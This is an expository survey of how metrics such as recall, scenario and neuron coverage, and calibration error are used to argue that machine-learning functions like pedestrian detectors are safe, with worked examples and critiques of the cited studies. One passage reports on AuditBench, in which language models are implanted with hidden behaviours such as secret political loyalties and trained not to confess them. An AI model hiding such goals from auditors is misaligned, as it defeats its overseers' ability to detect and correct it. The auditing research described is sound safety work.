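# How well metrics show that a machine-learning function is safe

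## Safety properties and what a metric must show about them

A machine-learning function is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples are the pedestrian detector in a car and the language model behind a chatbot. Before such a function goes into service, its developers have to argue that it is safe enough. They usually base this argument on metrics, which are rules that turn test results into numbers, such as the share of pedestrians detected in test images, the crashes per million miles, or the score on a list of harmful requests. Computing a metric is mostly routine, but it is much harder to establish that a good value is evidence of safety.

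Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a learned model as a mapping f from a space of inputs X to a space of outputs Y. Once training has ended the mapping stays fixed, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will miss that pedestrian every time the identical image comes up. Nothing about the error is random. It still makes sense to speak of a probability of failure, because the world supplies the images, and it supplies some kinds far more often than others:

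P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x for which f(x) is wrong

The troublesome term is P(x), the probability that a given input occurs, since nobody knows it for a city street. (Language models usually add a random draw when they pick each word, so for them chance has a second way in.)

### Why nobody can specify safe behaviour input by input

A programmer writing a tax calculator can state the right output for every kind of input. Nobody can do this for camera images, because even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take more than 10^24,000 different forms. The wording of the requirement is also vague. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists what the instruction to detect a pedestrian in the road leaves open: which features make something a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector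 must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something dangerous. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) attributes the vagueness to a "semantic gap": people want more from the system than they manage to write down, and nothing in a grid of pixel values corresponds directly to the idea of a pedestrian.

Training data provide examples in place of a full specification. This lets machine learning work on such tasks, but it also leaves engineers with no document against which to check each output. Burton proposes stating safety properties instead of listing correct outputs. A safety property is a condition that the outputs must meet so that the surrounding system does no unacceptable harm. It may allow some bounded error on individual inputs.

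### The safety contract

Burton writes the condition as a contract with two parts, a set of assumptions A about the inputs and a set of guarantees G about the outputs. With I for the set of all inputs and M for the machine-learning system, the contract is:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The contract holds if, for every input that meets the assumptions A, the output meets the guarantees G. Suppose that A restricts a detector to urban roads, speeds up to 50 km/h and a clean camera, and that G requires a box around every pedestrian within 40 metres, placed to within 20 centimetres. If mud covers the lens, A is false, so the contract holds whatever the detector does. The contract therefore protects people only if some other part of the system keeps the car within the conditions in A, and Burton notes that this needs a separate argument.

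No detector of practical interest fulfils its contract on every input, and no tester could confirm it if one did. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a system works as built but not well enough, therefore requires developers to set a quantitative acceptance criterion. In Burton's version this is a number AC, the lowest probability of meeting the guarantees that is still tolerable:

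P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

The probability runs over the operating domain, the roads, weather and speeds for which the developers intend the system. Each input counts in proportion to how often it turns up there. Since nobody can compute this probability directly, a measured failure rate λ stands in for it:

λ = (test inputs that meet A but whose outputs violate G) ÷ (test inputs that meet A)

The developer then checks whether 1 − λ exceeds AC. The two expressions look alike, but λ weights every test input equally, however common it is on the road.

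For example, suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of day images and 2% of night images. Its failure rate is 1.05% on a test set with equal numbers of both, 0.29% in a fleet that does 10% of its driving at night, and 0.86% in a fleet that does 40% at night. If the acceptance criterion is a 99.5% success rate, the same detector fails on the test set, passes in the first fleet and fails in the second. It passes only in fleets that do less than about 21% of their driving at night. This test set overestimates the failure rate in both fleets, but one with only 5% night images would give 0.195% and underestimate it in both.

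An engineer who knew the real share of night driving could reweight the results, but would also need the shares of other conditions such as rain, low sun, roadworks and carnival costumes. Burton concedes that nobody can fully characterise the distribution for anything as complex as automated driving, so any measured rate is an approximation. Burton also wants test inputs to represent the operating domain and to be capable of exposing failures, and these aims conflict. A set with many difficult cases exposes more failures, so its λ no longer estimates the failure rate on the road.

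### Four kinds of property

The guarantees in a contract are usually too coarse to measure in one go. Burton sorts the properties that go into them under four headings:

- Task function: what the function has to do, for instance the kinds of object that a detector must report and the range of sizes and distances.
- Accuracy: how often, and by how much, outputs may depart from the ground truth, the correct answer against which testers check them. This can include limits on how errors cluster, such as a maximum number of successive misses.
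- Robustness: outputs should survive small changes in the input, whether these come from lighting, sensor noise or deliberate tampering.
- Certainty: the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to each output, should match the chance that the output is right. Of all objects reported with a score of 0.8, about 80% should really be there.

Accuracy has the most familiar metrics. For example, a detector might report 90 pedestrians in a test set that contains 100. Of these reports, 80 match a real pedestrian, which normally means that the reported box overlaps the true one by more than a set fraction. The other 10 are false positives, such as a poster or litter bin reported as a pedestrian. The 20 pedestrians the detector missed are false negatives.

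Precision = 80 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.89, the share of reports that are right

Recall = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80, the share of real pedestrians that the detector found

Developers can trade precision against recall by changing the detector's confidence threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Average precision summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. The F1 score combines precision and recall at a single threshold as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.84 here.

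F1 treats misses and false alarms alike, and Burton doubts that safety engineers should. Later processing can often filter out a false detection that lasts one frame, whereas a missed pedestrian is harder to recover and may do more harm. F1 also treats all misses alike. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for perception in cars, describes a car approaching an intersection while its detector misses one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the proposed safety score, which accounts for the shrinking distance, drops from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames. The example shows that F1 can remain good when a crash is imminent. However, it is a single scenario chosen by the new metric's proponents, who acknowledge that performance and safety correlate strongly in most scenarios.

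### From a safety target to a target for the metric

How high should recall be? Pai works through a case in which the answer comes from the safety requirement of the whole system. An aircraft has a braking aid whose camera looks for No Entry signs during taxiing. The safety assessment lets the system overlook a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images on the approach, and the system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, so it fails when the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If every image is an independent trial with the same probability p of a miss, then:

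P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed from k = 7 to k = 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The sum stays under 2 in 10,000 as long as p is below about 0.124. Pai rounds down to 0.1 for safety and arrives at a requirement that a tester can check: recall of at least 0.9 per image. To pin the miss rate down to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, the tester needs about 26,400 independent samples. Halving that tolerance would quadruple the number.

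The derivation is unusually explicit, which makes its weakness easy to see. It treats 12 successive images of the same sign as independent, but they resemble one another, and whatever makes the detector miss the sign in one is likely to make it miss the sign in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses a given sign in all 12 images or in none. With recall of 0.9, it then overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and replies that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that the system must be verified on real, correlated sequences. That seems right, but it means that recall per image is not enough to support the safety claim, because the tester also has to know how the misses cluster.

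Many developers have not derived even this much. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, for assuming that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into target metrics and error rates for the AI component. This assumption does not hold for level 3 cars, which drive themselves while a human stands by to take over.

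### The inductive step

Burton puts the general form of the argument into one line. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the results of n metrics, each for some property of the model, and let VT₁ to VTₙ be the validation targets, the values that these results have to reach:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and … and Eₙ ≥ VTₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

The arrow in the safety contract was ordinary logical implication, but the arrow labelled "ind" here is an inductive step. Its left side supports its right side without entailing it, so every metric could reach its target and the system could still fail too often. Burton calls the gap between the two sides a "leap of faith", which the developer should make as small as possible.

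To help with that, a metric must measure its property accurately, and the property must bear on the failures that cause harm. A robustness score might perfectly measure how a detector reacts to sensor noise and still contribute little, if noise causes few of the dangerous misses on real roads. Burton asks for an argument on both points. On the second, Burton and Herd acknowledge that developers choose measurable properties that they *hypothesise* to be related to the guarantees. They use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate in operation.

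Safety engineers use "measure" in two senses. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Safety measure* (2025), a European glossary entry based on the vehicle standard ISO 26262, defines a safety measure as an activity or technical solution that avoids or controls failures or mitigates their harmful effects. For example, comparing the camera's detections with radar data to catch pedestrians the camera missed is a safety measure. The share of misses that the comparison catches is a measure in the other sense, a metric. A metric doesn't reduce risk by itself, but it may show how much risk a safety measure has removed.

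Burton divided the earlier literature into two groups. One dealt with the structure of assurance arguments, the organised cases by which developers justify a claim of safety. The other examined whether particular metrics and measures support meaningful statements about safety properties. Burton cited four studies in the second group: Cheng and colleagues (2018) on dependability metrics for neural networks, Henne and colleagues (2020) on uncertainty estimates, Schwaiger and colleagues (2021) on confidence calibration, and Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) on metrics for semantic segmentation, the labelling of every pixel in an image. According to Burton, the work on assurance arguments had not set detailed criteria for the evidence, and the metric studies had each improved one property without making clear how to get from that improvement to an acceptable level of safety. Burton wrote that researchers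 who propose a method have a responsibility to show that it also reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures.

### Ways to test a metric

Testing a metric means checking its construct validity, a term from the social sciences for how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language-model evaluation, observes that a test can return the same score every time and still miss a large part of its subject.

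One way to test a metric is to deliberately damage a working function, for example by mislabelling some of its training data or altering the network's weights, and compute the metric before and after. If the function has become worse in the relevant respect but the metric has not changed, the metric is unsuitable for that purpose. The advantage of this test is that the researcher knows the right answer, but planted faults may not resemble real ones, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that the two are equally hard to find.

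Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) tested this objection in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. They collected real bugs from four public datasets, planted artificial faults in the repaired programs, and trained each version several times. Then they compared the test inputs that exposed the real bug with those that exposed the planted one. Faults planted before training behaved more like real bugs than faults planted in the finished model. They also took much longer to produce, because each needs a new round of training. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which planting faults in the finished model was about 61 and about 150 times faster. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because it covers only bugs that researchers could reproduce and that did not simply crash the program.

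For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with implanted bad behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to confess to them. How often an audit succeeded depended heavily on how the behaviour was implanted. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations. The detection rate on implanted behaviours therefore partly reflects the implanting method, not just the quality of the audit.

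Researchers can also check a metric by comparing it with other metrics. It should rank systems in much the same order as metrics with the same label, and agree less with metrics that have different labels. Social scientists call these convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compared the rankings. Benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed only weakly. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. This may be because some BBQ questions can't be answered from the passage supplied, and a model may guess wrongly because of either social bias or poor reasoning.

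A label such as "bias" may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement between metrics as proof of bad construction. Strong agreement can also mislead, since two metrics may agree because they have the same flaw. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer-and-scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

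The most direct test of Burton's second link, from the property to the failures, is whether the metric predicts harm in the whole system. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the general form of this test, predictive validity, as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. For a detector, this means running it in a car or simulator that acts on its output, so that a miss changes what happens next, and checking whether detectors with better scores have fewer collisions. This is also the slowest test, because an acceptable collision rate is so low that it takes a very long time to measure.

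Finally, a metric may have worked once and worn out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best systems from one another and their scores approach the highest level anyone has observed. Such a benchmark may still serve as a minimum bar, but it cannot help a buyer or a regulator to pick the safer of two good systems. Their index compares the gap Δ between the best and the fifth-best model with the standard error SE of that gap:

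S = exp( −(Δ ÷ SE)² )

The saturation index S is near 1 when the gap is indistinguishable from noise. Akhtar and colleagues grade an index of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation, and 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, on subjects such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, reached that level.

That count depends on how SE is computed. The paper replaces the number of test items n with its square root to keep huge benchmarks from dominating. Take a benchmark of 10,000 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 94%. With the square root, S is about 0.91, which means very high saturation. With n itself, S is below 0.001, which means the one-point gap is real. In the paper's own check, the order of the benchmarks barely changed between the two versions (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same grade, so the order is more reliable than the count.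 Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test data secret made no visible difference, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did so.

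## Coverage metrics: how much the tests have exercised

A measured failure rate applies only to the conditions in the test set. A detector that finds every pedestrian in 10,000 sunny images may still miss people in the rain. Developers use coverage metrics to look for conditions that the tests have missed. A coverage metric is the share of items on a list that the tests have exercised. The items can be conditions outside the network, such as kinds of weather, or the network's internal states. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. If a line never runs, the tests cannot have found a bug in it.

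Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, used both kinds of list. They wanted metrics for four attributes of a dependable network, with driving as the main application:

- Robustness: the same property as in Burton's list.
- Interpretability: people can understand important aspects of what the network has learned.
- Completeness: the training data cover all important scenarios, as far as possible.
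- Correctness: the network performs its perception task without errors.

They proposed eight metrics, with at least two for each attribute. Besides coverage, these include a score for the confidence lost under perturbation and a table of confusions weighted by severity. Two others measure which parts of an image the network relies on. The tester covers small patches of the image one at a time and marks a position as "hot" if covering it pushes the probability of the right class below a threshold. In an example with a pedestrian, five of the nine hot positions lay on the person, which gives an interpretation precision of 5/9. The other four lay on the background, so the network was partly using the background to recognise the pedestrian. The second metric is the share of the person's positions that were hot, which was 5/30.

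Cheng and colleagues did not test any of these metrics against actual failures. They had built a tool for evaluating how useful the metrics were, and called a validated set of metrics their ultimate goal.

### Scenario coverage

Scenario coverage starts from a list of operating conditions, each with a few possible values. The worked example has three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), three road surfaces (stone, mud, tarmac) and two road shapes (straight, curvy). The tester counts pairs of values:

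Scenario coverage = pairs that occur in the dataset ÷ all possible pairs

There are 3 × 3 pairs of weather and surface, 3 × 2 of weather and shape, and 3 × 2 of surface and shape, so 21 in total. Suppose the dataset has one image of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curvy tarmac road in rain. Each fills three pairs, and coverage is 6/21, or 29%. A third image, of a curvy mud road under cloud, fills three new pairs and raises coverage to 9/21, or 43%. (The paper misprints one denominator as 2 + 6 + 6 instead of 9 + 6 + 6.)

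Counting pairs keeps the table manageable when the list is long. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs. In general, n conditions with at most α values each give at most C(n, 2) · α² pairs.

A test set can cover every pair of conditions and still miss combinations of three or more. In the small example, nine images are enough for 100% coverage if the road is curvy in sunshine on stone, under cloud on mud and in rain on tarmac, and straight in the other six combinations of weather and surface. These images include every pair but only 9 of the 18 full combinations. They show rain on mud, rain on bends and mud on bends, but no muddy bend in the rain. If the detector fails only on muddy bends in the rain, this test set will not reveal the failure, despite its full coverage.

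The score also depends on which conditions someone chose to list. Suppose that all nine images show daytime and someone adds "day or night" to the list. The number of pairs grows to 37, of which the images cover 29, so coverage drops from 100% to 78% although the dataset is the same. A lack of images for a condition that nobody thought to list, such as low sun, does not lower the score.

A single image covers a pair, and the tester can compute the metric from the labels without running the network. A network can therefore have any failure rate even when scenario coverage is high. Low coverage is more useful, because a pair with no images is a specific gap that the tester can fill with new ones.

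### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, units that each compute a number from the outputs of earlier units. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as an analogue of code coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. With N for the set of neurons, T for the test set and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on input x:

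NC = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| ÷ |N|

Neuron coverage rests on the hope that each neuron detects some feature of the input. If so, a neuron that stays inactive marks a part of the learned behaviour that the tests never reached. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Coverage thus depends on both the test set and the network, and it changes when developers retrain. It also depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage for eight networks on their original test images. The average was 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

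Cheng and colleagues objected that the activation of a single neuron usually has no strong connection to the output of the whole network. They extended the metric to groups of k neurons in one layer, and asked how many of the possible on-off patterns the inputs produce. For a layer of c neurons:

k-activation coverage = patterns observed ÷ (C(c, k) · 2^k)

A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 complete patterns, but its 32,640 pairs have only four patterns each, or 130,560 in total. As with weather and roads, counting pairs saves effort but ignores larger combinations. Any single image puts every pair of neurons into exactly one of its four patterns and so scores 25%, which is the lowest score a set of test images can get.

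### A field trial on retinas and tunnels

Fortiss, the German research institute where most of these metrics originated, packaged them with other tools as the Neural Network Dependability Kit. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes the kit's use in two commercial projects. The company Ubotica was building a network to recognise the eye disease diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Another company, ISSD, was building a system to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles with road-tunnel cameras.

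Both teams skipped scenario coverage. The retinal images came with too few labels to fill a scenario table. The tunnel team considered its environment so constant that it could manage variety by hand, but Sahu and colleagues note that snow and haze can reach cameras near the entrance and exit. The team eventually chose a model that coped better with sensor noise over one that coped better with weather, because sensor noise affects more cameras. A scenario table would at least have shown whether the data included snow at a tunnel mouth.

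Both teams measured neuron coverage. In the retinal network, they examined a layer of 512 neurons. On images of diseased eyes, pair coverage rose from 36% after the first pass through the training data to 64% after 20 passes, then fell to 34% after 110. The number of neurons that were on for some images and off for others fell from 344 after 20 passes to 88 after 110.

Neuron coverage fell because the network was changing, so using it to grade the test images would have wrongly suggested that they were getting worse. The developers took the fall to mean that the network had more neurons than it needed. They removed 74% of the network, which more than halved the prediction time and left the reported overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.9% instead of 77.0%. But accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, so the smaller network missed about four more of every hundred diseased eyes,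 arguably the most serious kind of error in screening.

The kit also includes a monitor for use in operation. It stores the on-off pattern that each training image produces in one layer, and warns when a new image produces a pattern it has not stored. In the retinal test, 27 of 3,483 images had unfamiliar patterns. The network misclassified nine of them, yet its average confidence on unfamiliar images was between 92% and 98%, depending on the true and predicted class. Sahu and colleagues conclude that confidence scores do not reliably identify unknown cases, which seems right. The monitor would not have helped much either, because 775 of the 784 images the network misclassified had familiar patterns and would have raised no warning.

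In the tunnel project, 40 images gave a pair coverage of 25.39% and 509 images gave 25.58%. Both are barely above the 25% that one image would give. The published counts imply that only 3 of the 255 neurons in the chosen layer switched between on and off across the 509 images. This could mean that tunnel images are all alike, or that the on-off state of this layer is a poor indicator of what the images contain. The team took the low activity as another reason to shrink the network.

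On a 32-minute test video, the finished tunnel system found all 97 stationary vehicles and all 186 pedestrians, while the older system missed 19 vehicles and 6 pedestrians. Sahu and colleagues credit the kit with helping to raise accuracy and robustness. But the older system used conventional image processing, and no second team built the same networks without the kit, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the metrics.

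### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Testing neuron coverage properly requires inputs on which the network is known to fail. Early supporters of the metric used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network err. They found that adding such examples to a test set tends to raise its coverage, and took this as a sign that high coverage helps to expose defects.

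Li, Ma and colleagues rejected the inference in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Coverage criteria divide the network's possible states into very many small cells. In a preliminary exploration, they found adversarial examples throughout this space, while natural images were sparse in it. A search designed to fool the network will therefore succeed almost anywhere, and its success is due to the search rather than the coverage it reaches. Li and colleagues also tested natural images alone and, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), found no correlation between the number of misclassified images in a test set and its coverage.

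Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the claim on a larger scale by raising coverage on purpose. They modified two standard attacks to reward a more even spread of activity among the neurons. By varying the weight of this reward and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks that recognise digits, recognise objects or steer a car. For each network, attack and threshold, they computed the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative.

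Raising coverage also had side effects. Of 64 correlations between coverage and standard measures of image realism, 44 linked higher coverage to less natural images. In one test with handwritten digits, the original images were spread evenly over the ten digits. After the procedure had raised coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the resulting images as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate many neurons in that network, so turning other digits into an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

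Harel-Canada and colleagues also explain why full coverage would be a poor target even if every neuron represented one clear feature. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image containing both covers the two neurons, so the tester never has to try a stop sign on an empty road. Pair coverage would avoid this particular problem because it requires all four on-off patterns of the two neurons.

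These results are evidence against using coverage as a goal for generating tests, and less clearly against using it to describe tests that already exist. The added term weakened the attack, whose average success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at the term's highest weight. Some of the negative correlations may come from this trade-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that they "do not claim that NC is useless".

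In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues asked whether increasing coverage leads to better networks. In ordinary software, developers write tests for lines that have not yet run, find bugs and fix them. The equivalent for a network is to add images that raise coverage and retrain. For each of eight image classifiers, the researchers built a series of 11 training sets, each with 250 more adversarial images than the last, chosen to increase coverage as much as possible. Coverage rose along the series, but the robustness measures rose and fell without a trend. Most rank correlations between the coverage criteria and the robustness measures were below 0.4 in absolute value.

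Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of finding adversarial examples. A coverage-guided tool fooled the networks with 62% to 94% of its images. An attack that ignores coverage and follows the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that most increases the network's error, succeeded with 89% to 100%, and its largest change to any pixel was much smaller. When they restricted the gradient attack so that its images would add little coverage, it still succeeded almost every time. This is perhaps the strongest evidence against neuron coverage as a safety metric, because if errors are this easy to find among states the tests have already covered, covering the rest cannot give much assurance that few errors remain.

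The retraining results were less one-sided, because each kind of retraining mainly helped against its own kind of attack. Networks retrained on coverage-guided images mostly got better at handling similar images, but almost all of them still failed on nearly every image from the gradient attack. Networks retrained on gradient attacks improved against those attacks, reaching accuracies between 10% and 51%, but gained little or nothing against the coverage-guided images. Yang, Shi and colleagues replicated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and confirmed that gradient-based testing beats coverage-driven testing.

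Both of the large 2020 studies treat adversarial examples as the faults to find, but these, like planted bugs, may differ from the faults that occur in use. A pedestrian detector on an ordinary street has to cope with darkness and partly hidden people far more often than with optimised pixel changes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) makes this objection, but also reports that earlier studies found no significant correlation between coverage and misclassified inputs. It adds that counting misclassified images is itself misleading. A hundred missed pedestrians in dark coats may all have one cause, and a test set that exposes ten causes once each is more valuable than one that exposes a single cause a hundred times. The paper proposes grouping failures into clusters that probably share a cause, and counting the clusters.

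### Replies and newer criteria

Supporters of coverage have mostly replied by changing what it counts. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) responds directly to Li and colleagues by looking at which combinations of values occur in one set of natural inputs but not in another. This replaces the comparison with all conceivable combinations, most of which never occur in natural inputs. On this basis, the paper claims to refute the finding about natural inputs. But it uses combinations of input values, so its reply supports coverage of the input space, which is closer to the scenario table than to neuron coverage.

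Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, give a practical reason to prefer measuring coverage of inputs. Developers constantly retrain networks, which makes criteria that depend on a network's structure burdensome to use. They recommend using measures that do not depend on the implementation alongside those that do.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), a neuron-based metric that uses no thresholds. For each layer, it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, then adds up the results over all layers. Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good criterion and reported that only NLC met them all. They also reported that it ranked test sets correctly where other criteria failed.

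Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute that NLC measures coverage at all. Coverage should never fall when somebody adds a test, since the earlier tests have still run. Suppose that two inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The variance, which NLC uses for a single neuron, is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty and proposed to update the value only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the two milder inputs come first, the final value is 62.5, and if they come last it is 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order alone could lower NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell from it when to stop testing. (Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had earlier helped to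 develop a rival criterion.)

Kim and colleagues also criticize how Yuan and colleagues tested NLC, and this criticism has broader implications. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than a set of ordinary images because it exposes more faults. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers less of the program than a broad suite of tests that all pass.

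If they are right, the lack of correlation found in 2019 and 2020 does not refute neuron coverage as a measure of breadth. A safety argument would then need another reason to think that such breadth makes dangerous failures less likely, and the studies so far do not provide one. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Kim and colleagues mention a more promising criterion, Input Domain Coverage, which has shown a strong correlation with fault detection. It uses a second network to compress inputs into a small set of features and counts the combinations of features that the tests contain, so it too measures coverage of the inputs.

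*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* gives an argument that would apply even to a much better neuron criterion. Neurons reflect what the network learned from its training data. If the training images contained no wheelchair users and no neuron responds to wheelchairs, a test set without wheelchair users could still reach full coverage. High coverage may only mean that the tests omit the same cases as the training data, and those are the cases a safety engineer needs to find.

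### Coverage for language models

Almost all of this work dealt with image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied established and newer criteria, including a version of NLC, to five language models from families such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. All five are much older and smaller than current chatbots.

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage criteria are sensitive to errors by comparing inputs that made a model fail with inputs to which they had only added noise. Any new input may raise coverage, so the noisy inputs serve as a control, which many earlier studies lacked. The inputs that caused failures raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noisy ones, so most of the apparent sensitivity to errors was sensitivity to new inputs in general.

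The criteria were better at measuring variety. They tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 combinations of settings, and how many categories the inputs came from in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced slightly more adversarial inputs, a gain of 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. Ren and colleagues conclude that the criteria are useful for assessing simple diversity but "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors, and that developers should weigh the small benefit against the computation the criteria require on very large models.

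Neuron activity can still be informative about individual inputs. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found clear differences in coverage between ordinary requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A detector built on neuron activations told the two apart with 93.61% accuracy. Like the retinal monitor, the detector checks inputs while a model is in use, and its accuracy doesn't show that a test set was thorough. Detecting jailbreaks this way and measuring test coverage both require access to the model's internal activations, so a buyer or regulator who can only send prompts to the model cannot compute neuron coverage.

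## Calibration: whether a detector's confidence matches its accuracy

Calibration, which Burton lists as certainty, is how closely confidence scores match the share of outputs that are correct. The retinal network was poorly calibrated on unfamiliar images, where it gave high confidence scores but was often wrong. Calibration matters in a car because the planning software may brake for a pedestrian with a score of 0.9 and ignore one with a score of 0.2. If half of the boxes scored 0.2 contain a real pedestrian, software that ignores them will drive the car towards people the detector has found.

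### Computing the calibration error

A tester cannot check a single score, because one box is simply right or wrong. The usual method is to sort the boxes into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its boxes that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) · |prec(b) − conf(b)|, summed over all bins b

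Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, N is the total number of boxes, and prec(b) and conf(b) are the precision and average score of the boxes in that bin. Whether a box counts as correct depends on its overlap with the true box, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose a detector reports 200 boxes, which the tester sorts into three bins:

| Bin | Boxes | Average score | Right | Precision | Gap |
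|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 60 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| High | 100 | 0.90 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14

This detector is overconfident in every bin. An underconfident detector with the same gaps would also score 0.14, since the formula ignores their direction.

### Before and after box selection

A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for the same person. Non-maximum suppression reduces them to one. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. A lower threshold deletes more boxes.

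Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *From Black-box to White-box*, measured calibration on both sides of this step. They took two pretrained detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and ran them on the validation images of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They used only boxes for people, with scores of at least 0.3, because the many boxes with very low scores would otherwise have dominated the average. With a required overlap of 0.6 for a correct box, the calibration errors were:

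| Suppression threshold | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 21.8% |
| 0.75 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 20.9% |

Faster R-CNN was fairly well calibrated before suppression and highly overconfident afterwards. To see how this can happen, suppose a detector finds 10 real people with 8 boxes each and 10 phantom people with 2 boxes each, and gives every box a score of 0.8. Of the 100 boxes, 80 are right, so calibration is perfect. Suppression leaves one box per person, real or phantom, and only 10 of the remaining 20 are right. Precision has dropped to 0.5, but the scores are still 0.8.

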